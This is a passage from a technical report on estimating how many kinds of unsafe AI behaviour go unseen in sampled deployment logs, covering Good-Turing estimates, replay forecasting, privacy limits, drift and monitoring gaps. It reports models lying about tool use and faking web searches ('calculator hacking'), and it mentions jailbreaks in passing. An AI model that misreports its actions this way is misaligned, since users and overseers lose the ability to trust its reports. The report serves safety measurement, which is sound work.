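A few severe cases dominate the weighted total. Suppose that 54 of the 60 singletons are minor, with a weight of 1, five are serious, with a weight of 10, and one is extremely serious, with a weight of 100. The weighted total is 204 per million, and almost half comes from a single session. If the sample had missed that session, the total would have been 104 per million.

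Reporting each severity level separately is more informative. In this example, about 5,350 of the unreviewed sessions would show a new minor kind of behaviour, about 500 a new serious kind and about 100 a new extremely serious kind, though the last figure is little better than a guess. There may be no cases at the highest level. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an OpenAI monitor covering tens of millions of internal coding sessions produced about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the top level.

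Severity ratings contain errors too. Sharma and colleagues had a model rate conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But one level can be the difference between moderate and severe, so the count of severe cases could still be inaccurate.

### Checking the labels

The developer can measure how much the labelling matters by having two teams sort the same flagged sessions without seeing each other's categories. If one team finds 60 kinds that appear once and 20 that appear twice, while the other finds 40 and 30, the developer should report that the minimum number of unseen kinds is between 27 and 90, before allowing for chance. If models do the sorting, they should come from different developers, because closely related models are likely to share blind spots.

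A safety team could also check its conclusions by calculating the estimates at several levels of detail. Clio already arranges its clusters in a hierarchy, from thousands of narrow groups to a few dozen broad ones, and the team could do the same with kinds of behaviour. A conclusion that holds at every level does not depend on how narrowly the team defined each kind. In the invented data, the claim that thousands of unreviewed sessions show something new would hold at the levels tried above, but the claim that there are at least 90 unseen kinds would not.

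Someone other than the original reviewer should also reread every singleton, to remove false alarms and find any that belong with a known kind. The 20 kinds seen twice need the same check, because Chao1 depends on them just as heavily and they involve only 40 sessions.

Rereading only the sessions labelled as rare kinds would bias the estimate, because it can remove singletons but cannot find new kinds that reviewers misfiled under common ones. If 3% of the other 1,940 unsafe sessions each belonged to a separate new kind, there would be about 58 more singletons, and the Chao1 estimate would rise to about 350. Rereading a random 200 of those sessions would find about six such mistakes, enough to show that the original count of singletons was far too low.

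## Sessions that are never logged

A random review supports conclusions only about the sessions reviewers could have picked, called the sampling frame. In the invented data set, the frame was all 100 million sessions. Suppose the developer can never sample 30 million of them, and the reviewers drew their million from the other 70 million and got the same counts. The missing mass is still 60 per million, but it applies only to the 69 million unreviewed sessions inside the frame. About 4,140 of those should show a new kind of behaviour, or roughly 2,800 to 5,500 with the usual margin of error.

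The counts put no limit on how many of the 30 million unlogged sessions show a new kind of unsafe behaviour. If those sessions resemble the rest, about 1,800 do. But even if the developer knew that only 0.2% of them were unsafe, as in the log, the number could be anything from zero to 60,000. Reading all 70 million sessions in the frame would not narrow that range.

Survey researchers often give extra weight to groups that a sample under-represents. This fails when a group had no chance of being in the sample, because there is nothing to weight. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe a case from mathematics. Volunteers pruning a computer-checked proof in effect treated a definition or theorem as unused if no other file used it. Of the 454,574 items that no other file used, 96.5% were used within their own file.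 The rule ignored all same-file uses, so reweighting the uses it did count could not have recovered them.

### OpenAI's replay study

Published research on real traffic can use a sampling frame much smaller than a developer's total traffic. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of three earlier models. They wanted to forecast, before a new model's release, how it would behave.

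Their method replays old conversations. They pick user messages at random from an existing model's recent traffic, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next response. They then audit these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and use graders to detect known kinds. After the release, they run the same graders on real traffic to check how accurate the forecasts were.

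The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned misalignment or awareness of being tested, such as claiming to work in the background. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
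| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 across all the models. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that rates would not change from the previous model. They were closer than that simple guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on the study's average score. They did better in the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and were closer than the simple guess in eight of them.

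The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, not to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

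An error of that size matters more for rare behaviours. Calculator hacking was common enough to appear in a large simulation even at a twentieth of its real rate. A behaviour that occurs three times per million responses would drop to about 0.14 per million, so a simulation of a million responses would probably contain no examples. A Good–Turing estimate made from replayed conversations would apply to the simulation and could miss new kinds of behaviour that depend on the real service.

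The study's detection threshold of about 0.003% comes from a calculation like those earlier in this report. The researchers assume that there are at most ten new kinds, and that the audit always notices a new kind that appears at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a kind at the threshold would appear 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The chance of missing any kind above the threshold is therefore at most 5%.

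The assumed limit of ten new kinds makes little difference, since allowing for 1,000 would raise the threshold only to about 0.004%. The audit's sensitivity matters more. If the audit noticed a new kind only after 100 appearances, the threshold would be about 0.018%. The evidence for its sensitivity, which Williams and colleagues call limited, is that it would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour was fairly common. The audit found no new kinds in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

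All of these results apply to a filtered part of OpenAI's traffic. The study leaves out:

- users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, which do not appear in a user's history
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex
- OpenAI's own employees
- conversations with file attachments, which the researchers' software could not process.

The researchers checked their forecasts against traffic that had passed through the same filters, so the typical error of 1.5 does not account for differences between this traffic and the rest. If an audit finds no new behaviour in the filtered traffic, that is not evidence about sessions with Enterprise or API customers.

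In a separate experiment, OpenAI replayed about 120,000 employee sessions with Codex, using another model to imitate the responses of files, programs and websites. When the imitating model had enough supporting information, such as a copy of the code at the time, a model trying to tell the real session from the replay was right only about half the time. So replay can work for agents, but this sample was also drawn from a narrow set of sessions, since it included only employee sessions for which OpenAI had a full record of the code.

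### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers have no access to private logs, and a developer cannot read its unlogged sessions. Both could try public conversations instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to let their conversations be published.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour in real traffic were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 64% of the time.

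In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to the real one, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote the messages. But in the six categories most closely tied to agents, errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

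These tests roughly indicate how far misbehaviour rates can differ between two groups of users. If the rate of new kinds in the 30 million unlogged sessions differs from the rate in the log by up to a factor of 2.44 in either direction, about 740 to 4,400 of those sessions show something new. With a factor of 11, the range is about 160 to 20,000. Both ranges rest on analogy, because the tests measured known categories and did not count behaviours that appear in only one set of conversations.

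WildChat is also a poor stand-in for unlogged sessions because its users agreed to let anyone read their conversations, while many users with unlogged sessions took steps to stop even the developer from reading theirs. Sheahan and Carroll had expected that volunteered chats might not represent more sensitive uses.

### What developers keep

The sampling frame depends on what a developer stores, how long it stores it, and what it has permission to do with it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their terms on several pages, including OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my data?*. In late 2026 the main terms were these:

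| Traffic | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT chats that the user deletes (OpenAI) | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and de-identified data |
| ChatGPT Temporary Chats (OpenAI) | Possibly a copy for up to 30 days, for safety |
| OpenAI API, by default (OpenAI) | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API, Zero Data Retention (OpenAI) | No content in those logs, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
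| Claude consumer chats (Anthropic) | Deleted chats for up to 30 days; de-identified data for up to five years if the user allows training |
| Claude API, most models (Anthropic) | No conversation content by default, though some features store it |
| Claude API, Fable and Mythos models (Anthropic) | All content for at least 30 days, with some exceptions |

The sampling frame can leave out sessions that the developer has stored. OpenAI may keep a copy of a Temporary Chat for a month, but the replay study excluded these chats. A developer in this position could add them to its frame without collecting new data if its terms allowed a random safety review of the copies.

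The sampling frame also differs between models. Anthropic requires 30 days' data retention by default for its strongest models, so a review could cover a larger share of business traffic for Claude Fable 5.2 than for an older Claude model. Coverage is still incomplete because some customers have temporary permission to use Fable with zero data retention, and when a customer uses a model through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform, the retained data can stay on that platform.

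### How unlogged users may differ

Businesses with strict privacy agreements use AI for different work than the average ChatGPT user does. OpenAI says its customers handle material including financial records, health data, confidential business plans and unpublished research. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* names banks and makers of coding agents among the companies that want to keep control of their data, and healthcare and law among the industries Anthropic consulted. An agent that can move money or change a company's software can misbehave in ways that a chatbot cannot. Reviewers might never see those kinds of behaviour in consumer chats, however many they read.

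Unlogged sessions may also run on different models from logged ones. A customer who insists on zero data retention may have to use an older model, which has its own set of failures.

Unlogged sessions are not necessarily more dangerous than logged ones. Developers approve customers before granting them zero data retention, and a bank's staff may be less likely than anonymous users to try to make a model misbehave. Consumers probably choose Temporary Chats for private subjects, which could make some kinds of harm more common in those chats and others rarer.

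A developer can get some idea of the difference by holding out part of the log. For example, it could estimate the missing mass from consumer chats alone, then count how many of the API sessions it is allowed to read show a kind of unsafe behaviour that is absent from those chats. If the estimate is 60 per million but 600 per million of the API sessions show a new kind, the developer should not apply an estimate from chats to API customers whose sessions it cannot read. A good match would be only mildly reassuring, because customers who allow logging may still differ from those who refuse it.

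### Reviewing only flagged sessions

Under some arrangements, companies keep a session only if an automated classifier flags it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep and read content that its classifiers mark as a possible violation, while other content remains under the customer's privacy agreement. Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, even under zero data retention. Once ordinary logs expire, most of the remaining sessions may be flagged ones.

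A classifier mostly detects known problems, so it filters out the evidence that a Good–Turing estimate needs. Suppose it flags one in ten sessions in the invented data that show kinds appearing up to five times, and nine in ten that show more common kinds. Reviewers who see only the flagged sessions from the million will find about 16 singletons instead of 60. Some of those 16 appeared several times in the full sample but were flagged only once.

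The estimate falls to 16 per million, but the true chance that the next session shows a kind new to the reviewers rises to about 160 per million, because they have seen fewer kinds. The estimate is ten times too low because f_1/n now measures the chance that the next session both shows a new kind and gets flagged. A developer can't correct for this without knowing how often the classifier misses new kinds. Dividing by the number of flagged sessions instead of a million wouldn't fix the estimate, because it would give the share of flagged sessions that show something new.

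The replay study offers some evidence that selected sessions can be misleading. For its safety reports, OpenAI also tests models on prompts from real traffic that caused misbehaviour in the past. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases where the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Rates from random conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, while rates from the selected prompts did so in only seven. For extremism, the rate on the selected prompts was 0.0% for all four models, although the real rate rose about eighteenfold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

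Flagged sessions are still useful as a list of known kinds. Suppose the developer has an archive of flagged sessions from earlier months, and 25 of the 60 singletons in the random sample also appear in it. The other 35 do not, so the chance that the next session shows a kind absent from both the sample and the archive is about 35 per million. The developer should use the archive only to cross kinds off the list of singletons, not to add sessions to the sample.

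### Random review where the data are stored

A more direct remedy is to have software review a random sample of private sessions without showing them to the developer's staff. Systems that could do part of this already exist. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing runs automated checks on content that stays in storage the customer controls, or that OpenAI stores encrypted under the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of each alert. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can similarly keep activity data in the customer's own cloud account, and Anthropic says alerts go directly to the customer.

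Both systems look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or signs of stolen passwords. To estimate missing mass, they would also have to grade a random sample of sessions that triggered no alert, using a grader that can describe behaviour outside its existing categories. OpenAI may be close to having such a sample. Under a related arrangement called Private Retention, it may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated safety review, though it does not say how it chooses the sample.

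Grading even a modest sample of private sessions would give a far more informative estimate than a range of zero to 60,000. Suppose the software grades 300,000 of the 30 million private sessions and finds 18 that each show a kind of unsafe behaviour seen in no other session in the sample or the main review. The chance that a private session shows a new kind is then about 60 per million, which implies about 1,800 such sessions among those the software did not grade.

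The main difficulty is deciding whether two customers' sessions show the same kind of behaviour. If each customer's system keeps its own list, a kind that appears once at each of two customers is counted as two singletons. If this happened to all 20 kinds seen twice in the invented data, f_1 would rise from 60 to 100 and f_2 would fall to zero. The estimated missing mass would rise by two-thirds, and Chao1 would require dividing by zero. The systems could share a short description of each new behaviour, but even a short description could reveal something confidential about the one session it came from.

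Someone also has to check the singletons for false alarms. The developer's staff cannot read them, but the customer's staff could, as they already would for alerts under Anthropic's system. Private review would leave gaps if customers can decline it. Anthropic makes customer-owned storage and fully automated review optional, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

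### Counting without content

The Good–Turing estimate requires only the number of singletons and the number of sessions, so a developer could in principle calculate it without keeping any conversations. Anthropic already keeps some records of this type, since it retains the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention agreements. But the classifier would again have to be open-ended to count new kinds.

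Even a count can reveal what happened in a single session. Someone who knows about every session but one can infer from a change in f_1 from 59 to 60 that the last session showed a new kind of unsafe behaviour. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this. It requires adding enough random noise that including or excluding any one session changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

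A Good–Turing estimate needs little added noise. If each session shows at most one kind of unsafe behaviour, adding a session changes f_1 by at most 1. The standard method then adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 at ε = 1. Publishing f_2 as well raises this to about 2.8 for each count, because one session can lower f_1 and raise f_2 at the same time. The estimate of 60 already has a standard deviation of about 10 from chance, so the added noise makes little difference.

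Suresh (2019), in *Differentially private anonymized histograms*, shows how to publish the whole table of frequencies. The total error grows roughly as the square root of the number of items counted. For 2,000 unsafe sessions, that square root is about 45. He also shows that no method could do much better in the worst case, so a developer who needs only f_1 and f_2 would do better to publish just those.

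Protecting all of a customer's sessions takes more noise than protecting one session. If a single customer could account for 50 of the unsafe sessions in the sample, removing that customer could change f_1 by 50. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 70, which is larger than the number of singletons, 60. The developer could limit how many sessions each customer contributes, but the sample would then under-represent large customers.

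These calculations assume that a trusted party holds the exact counts and adds the noise. *Anonymized Histograms in Intermediate Privacy Models* (2022) shows how to do without one, for example by having each user send a scrambled message that is mixed with everyone else's before the analyst sees it. The error again grows roughly as the square root of the number of users, but users with nothing to report must also take part, because not sending a message would reveal that they had nothing to report. With a million participants, the error could be around 1,000, far too large to measure 60 singletons.

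Privacy rules make it much harder to publish what the rare behaviours were than how many there were. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private way to summarise chatbot conversations. The method groups similar conversations, adds noise to the size of each group, skips any group that falls below a threshold, and summarises the rest using only keywords from a prepared list. A behaviour seen only once would almost never pass such a threshold. A developer could therefore learn that 60 kinds of unsafe behaviour each appeared once, but not what they were, and so be unable to fix them.

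### Comparing two lists

Customers can notice and report unsafe behaviour in sessions the developer never sees. Their reports give the developer a second list of kinds of unsafe behaviour to compare with the reviewers' list. Ecologists use a similar comparison, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

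Suppose customers report 80 kinds of unsafe behaviour, and 50 of them are among the reviewers' 126. The reviewers found 50/80, or 62.5%, of the kinds on the customers' list. If they found the same share of all kinds, the total is 126/0.625, or about 202. In general, for lists of length n₁ and n₂ with m kinds in common, the estimate is

n₁n₂/m

Since the two lists together contain 156 kinds, about 46 would be on neither.

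The calculation assumes that a kind of behaviour on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. That is probably false here, because reviewers and customers both tend to notice common behaviours. This increases the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate too low. In this example, the estimated total of 202 is below the minimum of 126 + 90 = 216 that Chao1 gives for the reviewers' data alone.

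Other kinds of dependence push the estimate up. If customers mostly report failures of agents in unlogged sessions, while reviewers mostly see consumer chats, few kinds will be on both lists. With an overlap of 25 instead of 50, the estimate doubles to about 403. Takamatsu and colleagues describe a similar problem in earlier work on mathematics textbooks, which found citations both by label and by name. An author can cite a result using only one of the two, and only 21.4% of the citations found by label also turned up by name. The earlier work had no true total to check the estimate against, so the size of the overestimate is unknown.

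Mistakes in either list can also raise the estimate. Takamatsu and colleagues compared a text search with a complete record of the uses in their mathematical proof. They show that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true number divided by the share of correct entries on the other list. In their simplest search, 81.8% of the results were correct, so the estimate was 1.22 times the true number. A customer complaint about behaviour that never happened also raises the estimate, and so does failing to recognise that a customer and a reviewer have described the same kind of behaviour in different words. If the developer missed ten of the 50 matches, the estimated total would rise from 202 to 252.

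The errors can push the estimate in opposite directions, and the developer cannot tell from the two lists which error is larger, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower limit. Both lists also miss any behaviour that occurs only in unlogged sessions and that customers don't notice.

The 30 kinds that customers reported and reviewers did not find are more useful than the estimated total. If some of them are frequent in unlogged sessions, the developer has direct evidence that the sampling frame leaves out something important, even if the two lists are not independent. The developer can add those kinds to the grader's instructions and ask the customers who reported them to allow a random review of their sessions.

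## Repeated behaviour, model updates and changing use

Repetition among sessions does not cause problems when a developer reviews a random sample of sessions from a fixed log, but it does when the developer reviews whole accounts or wants to know about new users. Forecasting for next month is harder still, because the model and its uses may change.

### Counting by user

Suppose reviewers pick 500 users at random and read all 40 of each user's sessions, 20,000 in total. They find seven kinds of unsafe behaviour. Kinds A to E each come from a different user.

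| Kind | Sessions | Users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 |
| F | 12 | 9 |
| G | 2 | 2 |

Only D and E are singletons, so f_1/n is 2 in 20,000, or 100 per million. This is too low because the unreviewed sessions belong to other users. If the reviewers leave out one session that shows A, 39 others still show it, so A never looks new. They should leave out one user at a time instead. Five of the 500 users met a kind that no other user met, so the chance that the next user meets a new kind is about 1%. Those five kinds account for 50 sessions, so about 2,500 per million of the sessions from new users should show a kind absent from the sample, which is 25 times the first estimate.

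Most of the 2,500 per million comes from the one user who met A. Without that user, the figure would be about 500 per million. A single heavy user has less effect on the share of users, but with only five such users, the 95% interval for that share still runs from zero to about 2%.

Counting users instead of sessions also changes the lower limit on the number of unseen kinds. When we count sessions, two kinds appear once and two appear twice, so Chao1 gives a minimum of one unseen kind. When we count users, five kinds appear once and one appears twice, so the version that Chao and Colwell derive for sampling units gives a minimum of about 12. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2013), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, model the number of units that show a kind as binomial, which requires every unit to have the same chance of showing it, independently of the others. Users picked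 at random meet this condition even if some are much more active than others, but users found through a random sample of sessions don't, because heavy users are more likely to be included.

In a 1% random sample of sessions, counting users instead of sessions often makes little difference. If one user triggers a behaviour in 40 of the log's 100 million sessions, the sample has only a 6% chance of including two or more of them. But a business customer whose software triggers a behaviour in 10,000 sessions will contribute about 100 of them to the sample. The behaviour will look common, and it is common in the log, but no other customer has encountered it. Forecasts about new customers should therefore count it as a kind seen once. A developer can allow for this by recording how many users and customers, as well as sessions, showed each kind.

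Counting by user does not help if users copy one another. When a prompt that makes the model misbehave spreads online, thousands of people may trigger the same behaviour within days. The developer could count all sessions with nearly the same prompt as one unit, or group sessions by time.

### Samples made of sets

Eriksson provides a theory for data of this kind, in which each observation is a set. For a developer, each set would be the kinds of unsafe behaviour that one user encountered. His examples include phone calls, which link two people, and packs of trading cards, where the manufacturer controls how many rare cards go into each pack. The theory ignores repeats within a set because they don't affect when a kind is first discovered.

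The kinds within a set can depend on one another in any way, but the sets must be independent, and each can contain only a limited number of kinds. Eriksson shows why the limit is necessary by imagining that all the animals live in a single cave. An expedition finds either every species or none, and one that finds none learns nothing about how many there are. A jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions, could create a similar problem if it triggered dozens of kinds of unsafe behaviour at once.

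For predictions up to t = 1, the worst-case typical error of the Good–Toulmin formula grows in proportion to the maximum number of kinds of unsafe behaviour one user can encounter. If that maximum is three, the error bound is three times as large as it would be if the maximum were one. Long agent runs and professional testers have no obvious maximum.

Eriksson offers a rough check on whether the dependence matters. The analyst counts the pairs of kinds that first turned up in the same set. If such pairs are few compared with the number of kinds discovered, the analyst can probably ignore the dependence.

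### Runs of similar sessions

Reviewers who read every session in a stretch of traffic will often find that neighbouring sessions are alike. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) study this problem for Markov sequences, where the probabilities for the next item depend only on the current one. In their simplest example, each item either repeats the one before it or is a fresh random draw.

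If repeats and fresh draws are equally likely, and there are 1.2 times as many equally common kinds as items in the sample, the missing mass is about 66%. But f_1/n averages only about 16%, because a kind that immediately repeats is no longer a singleton. In simulations of this example, the error of f_1/n did not shrink as the sample and the number of kinds grew together.

Their remedy, Windowed Good–Turing, leaves out each item in turn, together with its neighbours on both sides, and checks whether the item's kind appears anywhere in what remains. Ordinary Good–Turing is the special case in which the window contains only the item itself. In the example above, the error began to shrink with sample size once the window reached seven neighbours on each side. Longer windows were only slightly less accurate, even when the items were independent, so a window that is too long is safer than one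 that is too short.

The same idea could deal with a prompt that spreads online. Suppose that eight of the invented kinds seen twice, and three of those seen three times, each appeared only within a single week. If the analyst leaves out a week on either side of each session, all 25 sessions that showed these kinds count as showing something new, and the estimate rises from 60 to 85 per million.

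Pananjady and colleagues prove that the method's worst-case error is close to the lowest possible, but their proof relies on several assumptions. The rules for how one item follows another must never change. Items must also be nearly independent once they are a limited number of steps apart, called the mixing time, and the analyst must choose a window somewhat longer than that without looking at the data. If the mixing time is 100 sessions, a million sessions provide only about as much information as 10,000 independent ones. The proof then limits the typical error only to roughly a few percentage points, which is far too large for estimating a missing mass of 0.006%.

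The method also estimates the long-run share of sessions that would show a new kind of unsafe behaviour. The chance that the next session shows one may be quite different, since that session may repeat the last one.

In practice, the analyst will not know the mixing time. Pananjady and colleagues suggest measuring the share of the last third of the sequence that shows kinds absent from the first third. The analyst then picks the shortest window that gives roughly the same share when applied to the first third alone. They have no proof that this works, and in their tests it needed large samples when repeats were very common. The procedure also does not distinguish repetition from drift. If a model update brings in new kinds before the last third, the procedure will select a long window, although no window would let the analyst predict an update.

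Results from written text are mixed on how much repetition matters. In *The Effects of Lexical Specialization on the Growth Curve of the Vocabulary*, Baayen examines why the first half of a text contains fewer different words than random drawing predicts. He finds a strong effect from topics, which cause a text's key words to appear in clusters. But when Pananjady and colleagues tried their method on *A Tale of Two Cities*, every window size they tested gave a similar error, including the one that gives ordinary Good–Turing, possibly because topics last for whole chapters, far longer than a window of a few dozen words.

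### When the probabilities change

A model update can change the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour at once. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the measured rate of hateful content in Williams and colleagues' data rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 responses, while help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7. Calculator hacking appeared with the same update. Developers also change a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) and fix known faults. Users change as well, and Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new connections to other companies' tools, and the seasons as possible causes. They add that a change in privacy rules can alter which conversations a developer can study.

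Suppose the developer sorts the million reviewed sessions by time and finds that 50 of the 60 singletons are in the last 200,000. If the probabilities had stayed the same, each singleton would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. The last fifth would then contain about 12, give or take three, so 50 is far too many to be due to chance.

The current rate of new kinds is then about 50 in 200,000, or 250 per million. The argument from leaving out one session at a time still applies if the analyst leaves out only recent sessions. A recent session shows a new kind if no other session in the million shows that kind. The older sessions serve only as a list of known kinds, so it doesn't matter that they came from a different mix of behaviour.

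The original figure of 60 per million is still correct for the log as a whole. The older part has 79.2 million unreviewed sessions at 12.5 per million, or 990 sessions showing a kind of unsafe behaviour absent from the sample. The recent part has 19.8 million at 250 per million, which adds 4,950 and gives the same total of 5,940 as before. But if the recent rate holds, about 25,000 of the next 100 million sessions will show such a kind, compared with 6,000 at the original rate.

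### Variation within one deployment

Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour change considerably while the same model is in use, so starting a new count with each model may not be enough. They compared the variation in weekly rates within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with the changes from one model to the next. The variation within a deployment was larger for the median category, but the change between models was larger for the categories that varied most (above the 75th percentile).

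They warn that changes to system prompts and other adjustments during each deployment confound the comparison. Some of the apparent change in use may therefore come from the developer's adjustments.

Chance probably accounts for some of it too. The study had about 200,000 conversations for each of these models, spread over roughly 14, 4 and 7 weeks. If the weekly rates come from those conversations, each model averaged between about 14,000 and 50,000 conversations a week. A category with a true rate of 5 per 100,000 would then produce only about one to three cases a week, and its measured rate could easily double or halve even if the true rate stayed the same. The researchers left out weeks with less than half the usual number of conversations, which removes the noisiest figures, but the remaining weeks still have this problem.

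The finding also concerns categories that the graders already knew about, so it doesn't directly show how often new kinds appear. I think it is still good evidence against treating a deployment as one unchanging source of data. Williams and colleagues, who had sampled old conversations from a long period for broader coverage, similarly concluded that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

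### Choosing a time window

A short window is up to date but contains few singletons (kinds seen once). The table continues the example in which, 200,000 sessions ago, the rate of new kinds jumped to 250 per million sessions. The intervals assume that each window contains one kind seen twice for every three singletons.

| Most recent sessions used | Singletons among them | Estimate per million | 95% interval |
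|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 13 | 260 | 80 to 440 |
| 200,000 | 50 | 250 | 160 to 340 |
| 400,000 | 52 | 130 | 85 to 175 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 60 | 40 to 80 |

The two longest windows give the narrowest intervals, but both miss the true value. The margin of error accounts only for chance, so it does not show whether the data are out of date.

The analyst should shorten the window without discarding the older sessions entirely. In the invented data with no drift, reviewers who kept only the last 200,000 sessions would have about 33 singletons and would estimate the missing mass at about 160 per million. That estimate would include some kinds they had already found in the older sessions.

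When drift is gradual, there is no single date at which to start the window. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) divides the error into statistical error, which comes from having too few observations, and drift error, which comes from using old ones. A longer window reduces the statistical error but can increase the drift error. If there are k possible outcomes and the distribution shifts by at most Δ at each step, the best window contains roughly (k/Δ²)^(1/3) observations and the resulting error is roughly (kΔ)^(1/3). If drift becomes twice as fast, the best window is about 37% shorter and the error about 26% larger. Some error remains however long the developer has been collecting data.

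Since nobody knows Δ in advance, Mazzetto's algorithm tries windows of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each ending at the present. It compares the estimate from each longer window with those from shorter ones. If they differ by more than chance could explain, it stops and keeps the longest window that passed. Unlike earlier methods, it does not need a fixed list of outcomes of known length, so it can handle kinds of behaviour that appear and disappear.

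The algorithm still assumes that observations are independent, and it is too coarse for a safety log because it estimates the whole distribution. In a window of 200,000 sessions, its allowance for chance is about 0.02 at 95% confidence. New kinds at a rate of 250 per million shift the distribution by only about 0.00025, so the algorithm would not detect them. Checking the dates of the singletons is much more sensitive.

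In their study of business records, Imenkamp and colleagues use species estimation to set the length of each window. Their program adds events to a window and keeps estimating the window's coverage, which is one minus the missing mass. It closes the window when the estimated coverage passes a threshold, which it adjusts according to how quickly coverage has been improving.

The method was tested on simulated records with known changes and on real records. In a simulation where a process slowly became more complex, the average window grew from 9.3 events before the change to 11.3 during it and 13.3 afterwards. For hospital records of sepsis patients, a diagram of the process was built from each window and scored on how well it matched the records. The method's windows scored an average of 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for fixed windows of 20 events and 0.62 for windows that started at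 each patient's registration.

These results do not carry over easily to a safety review. The windows averaged a few dozen events at most, and they were used to map common steps, not to estimate what was missing. In a log where 99.8% of sessions show nothing unsafe, coverage would look almost perfect from the start. The rule also lengthens the window when behaviour becomes more varied, but if a recent update caused the variety, a longer window brings in more sessions from before the update. An analyst who stops as soon as estimated coverage is high will also tend to stop when f_1 happens to be low, which makes the missing mass look smaller than it is.

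A simpler approach is to start a new window at each model release or major change of system prompt, and to keep a list of the kinds found in earlier sessions. These windows may be short. Williams and colleagues' data for GPT-5.1 cover less than four weeks, and their data for GPT-5.2 begin two days after the GPT-5.1 data end. For GPT-5.4, they measured real traffic from 7 to 21 days after release. A developer who wants a million reviewed sessions from one model may therefore have to review them within a month. If the window contains only a few singletons, the Poisson interval of Chang and colleagues is the better choice.

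### Fixes that follow discovery

Fixing a behaviour changes the counts as well as the model. Suppose review happens during deployment, and the developer permanently fixes each kind as soon as reviewers see it. In the invented data, all 126 kinds would then appear exactly once, and f_1/n would be 126 per million. The unseen kinds would be the same as before, so the true missing mass would still be about 60 per million. Chao1 would fail because f_2 would be zero.

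Imenkamp and colleagues point out that estimators of completeness assume every kind will eventually turn up again, so if a change removes a behaviour, the sample may never look complete.

Using recent singletons mostly solves this problem. If the developer fixed every kind immediately, about 13 of the 126 first appearances would fall in the last 200,000 sessions, which gives 65 per million. Reviewing a stored log from before the fixes also works, because the developer's later changes can't affect it.

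Fixes are often partial. If a fix stops a model from deleting files in one situation but not in another, reviewers have to decide whether the remaining failures are a new kind. If they treat two sessions as the same kind only when one fix would deal with both, the remaining failures count as a new kind. A series of narrow fixes can therefore keep adding new kinds even if the model gets no worse.

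### Users who search for weak spots

Some users deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They choose each prompt based on the result of the last one, so their sessions are not independent, and the probability of each kind of unsafe behaviour changes as they learn. Fuzzing, in which a program tests software by altering inputs that previously led to new behaviour, has the same problem.

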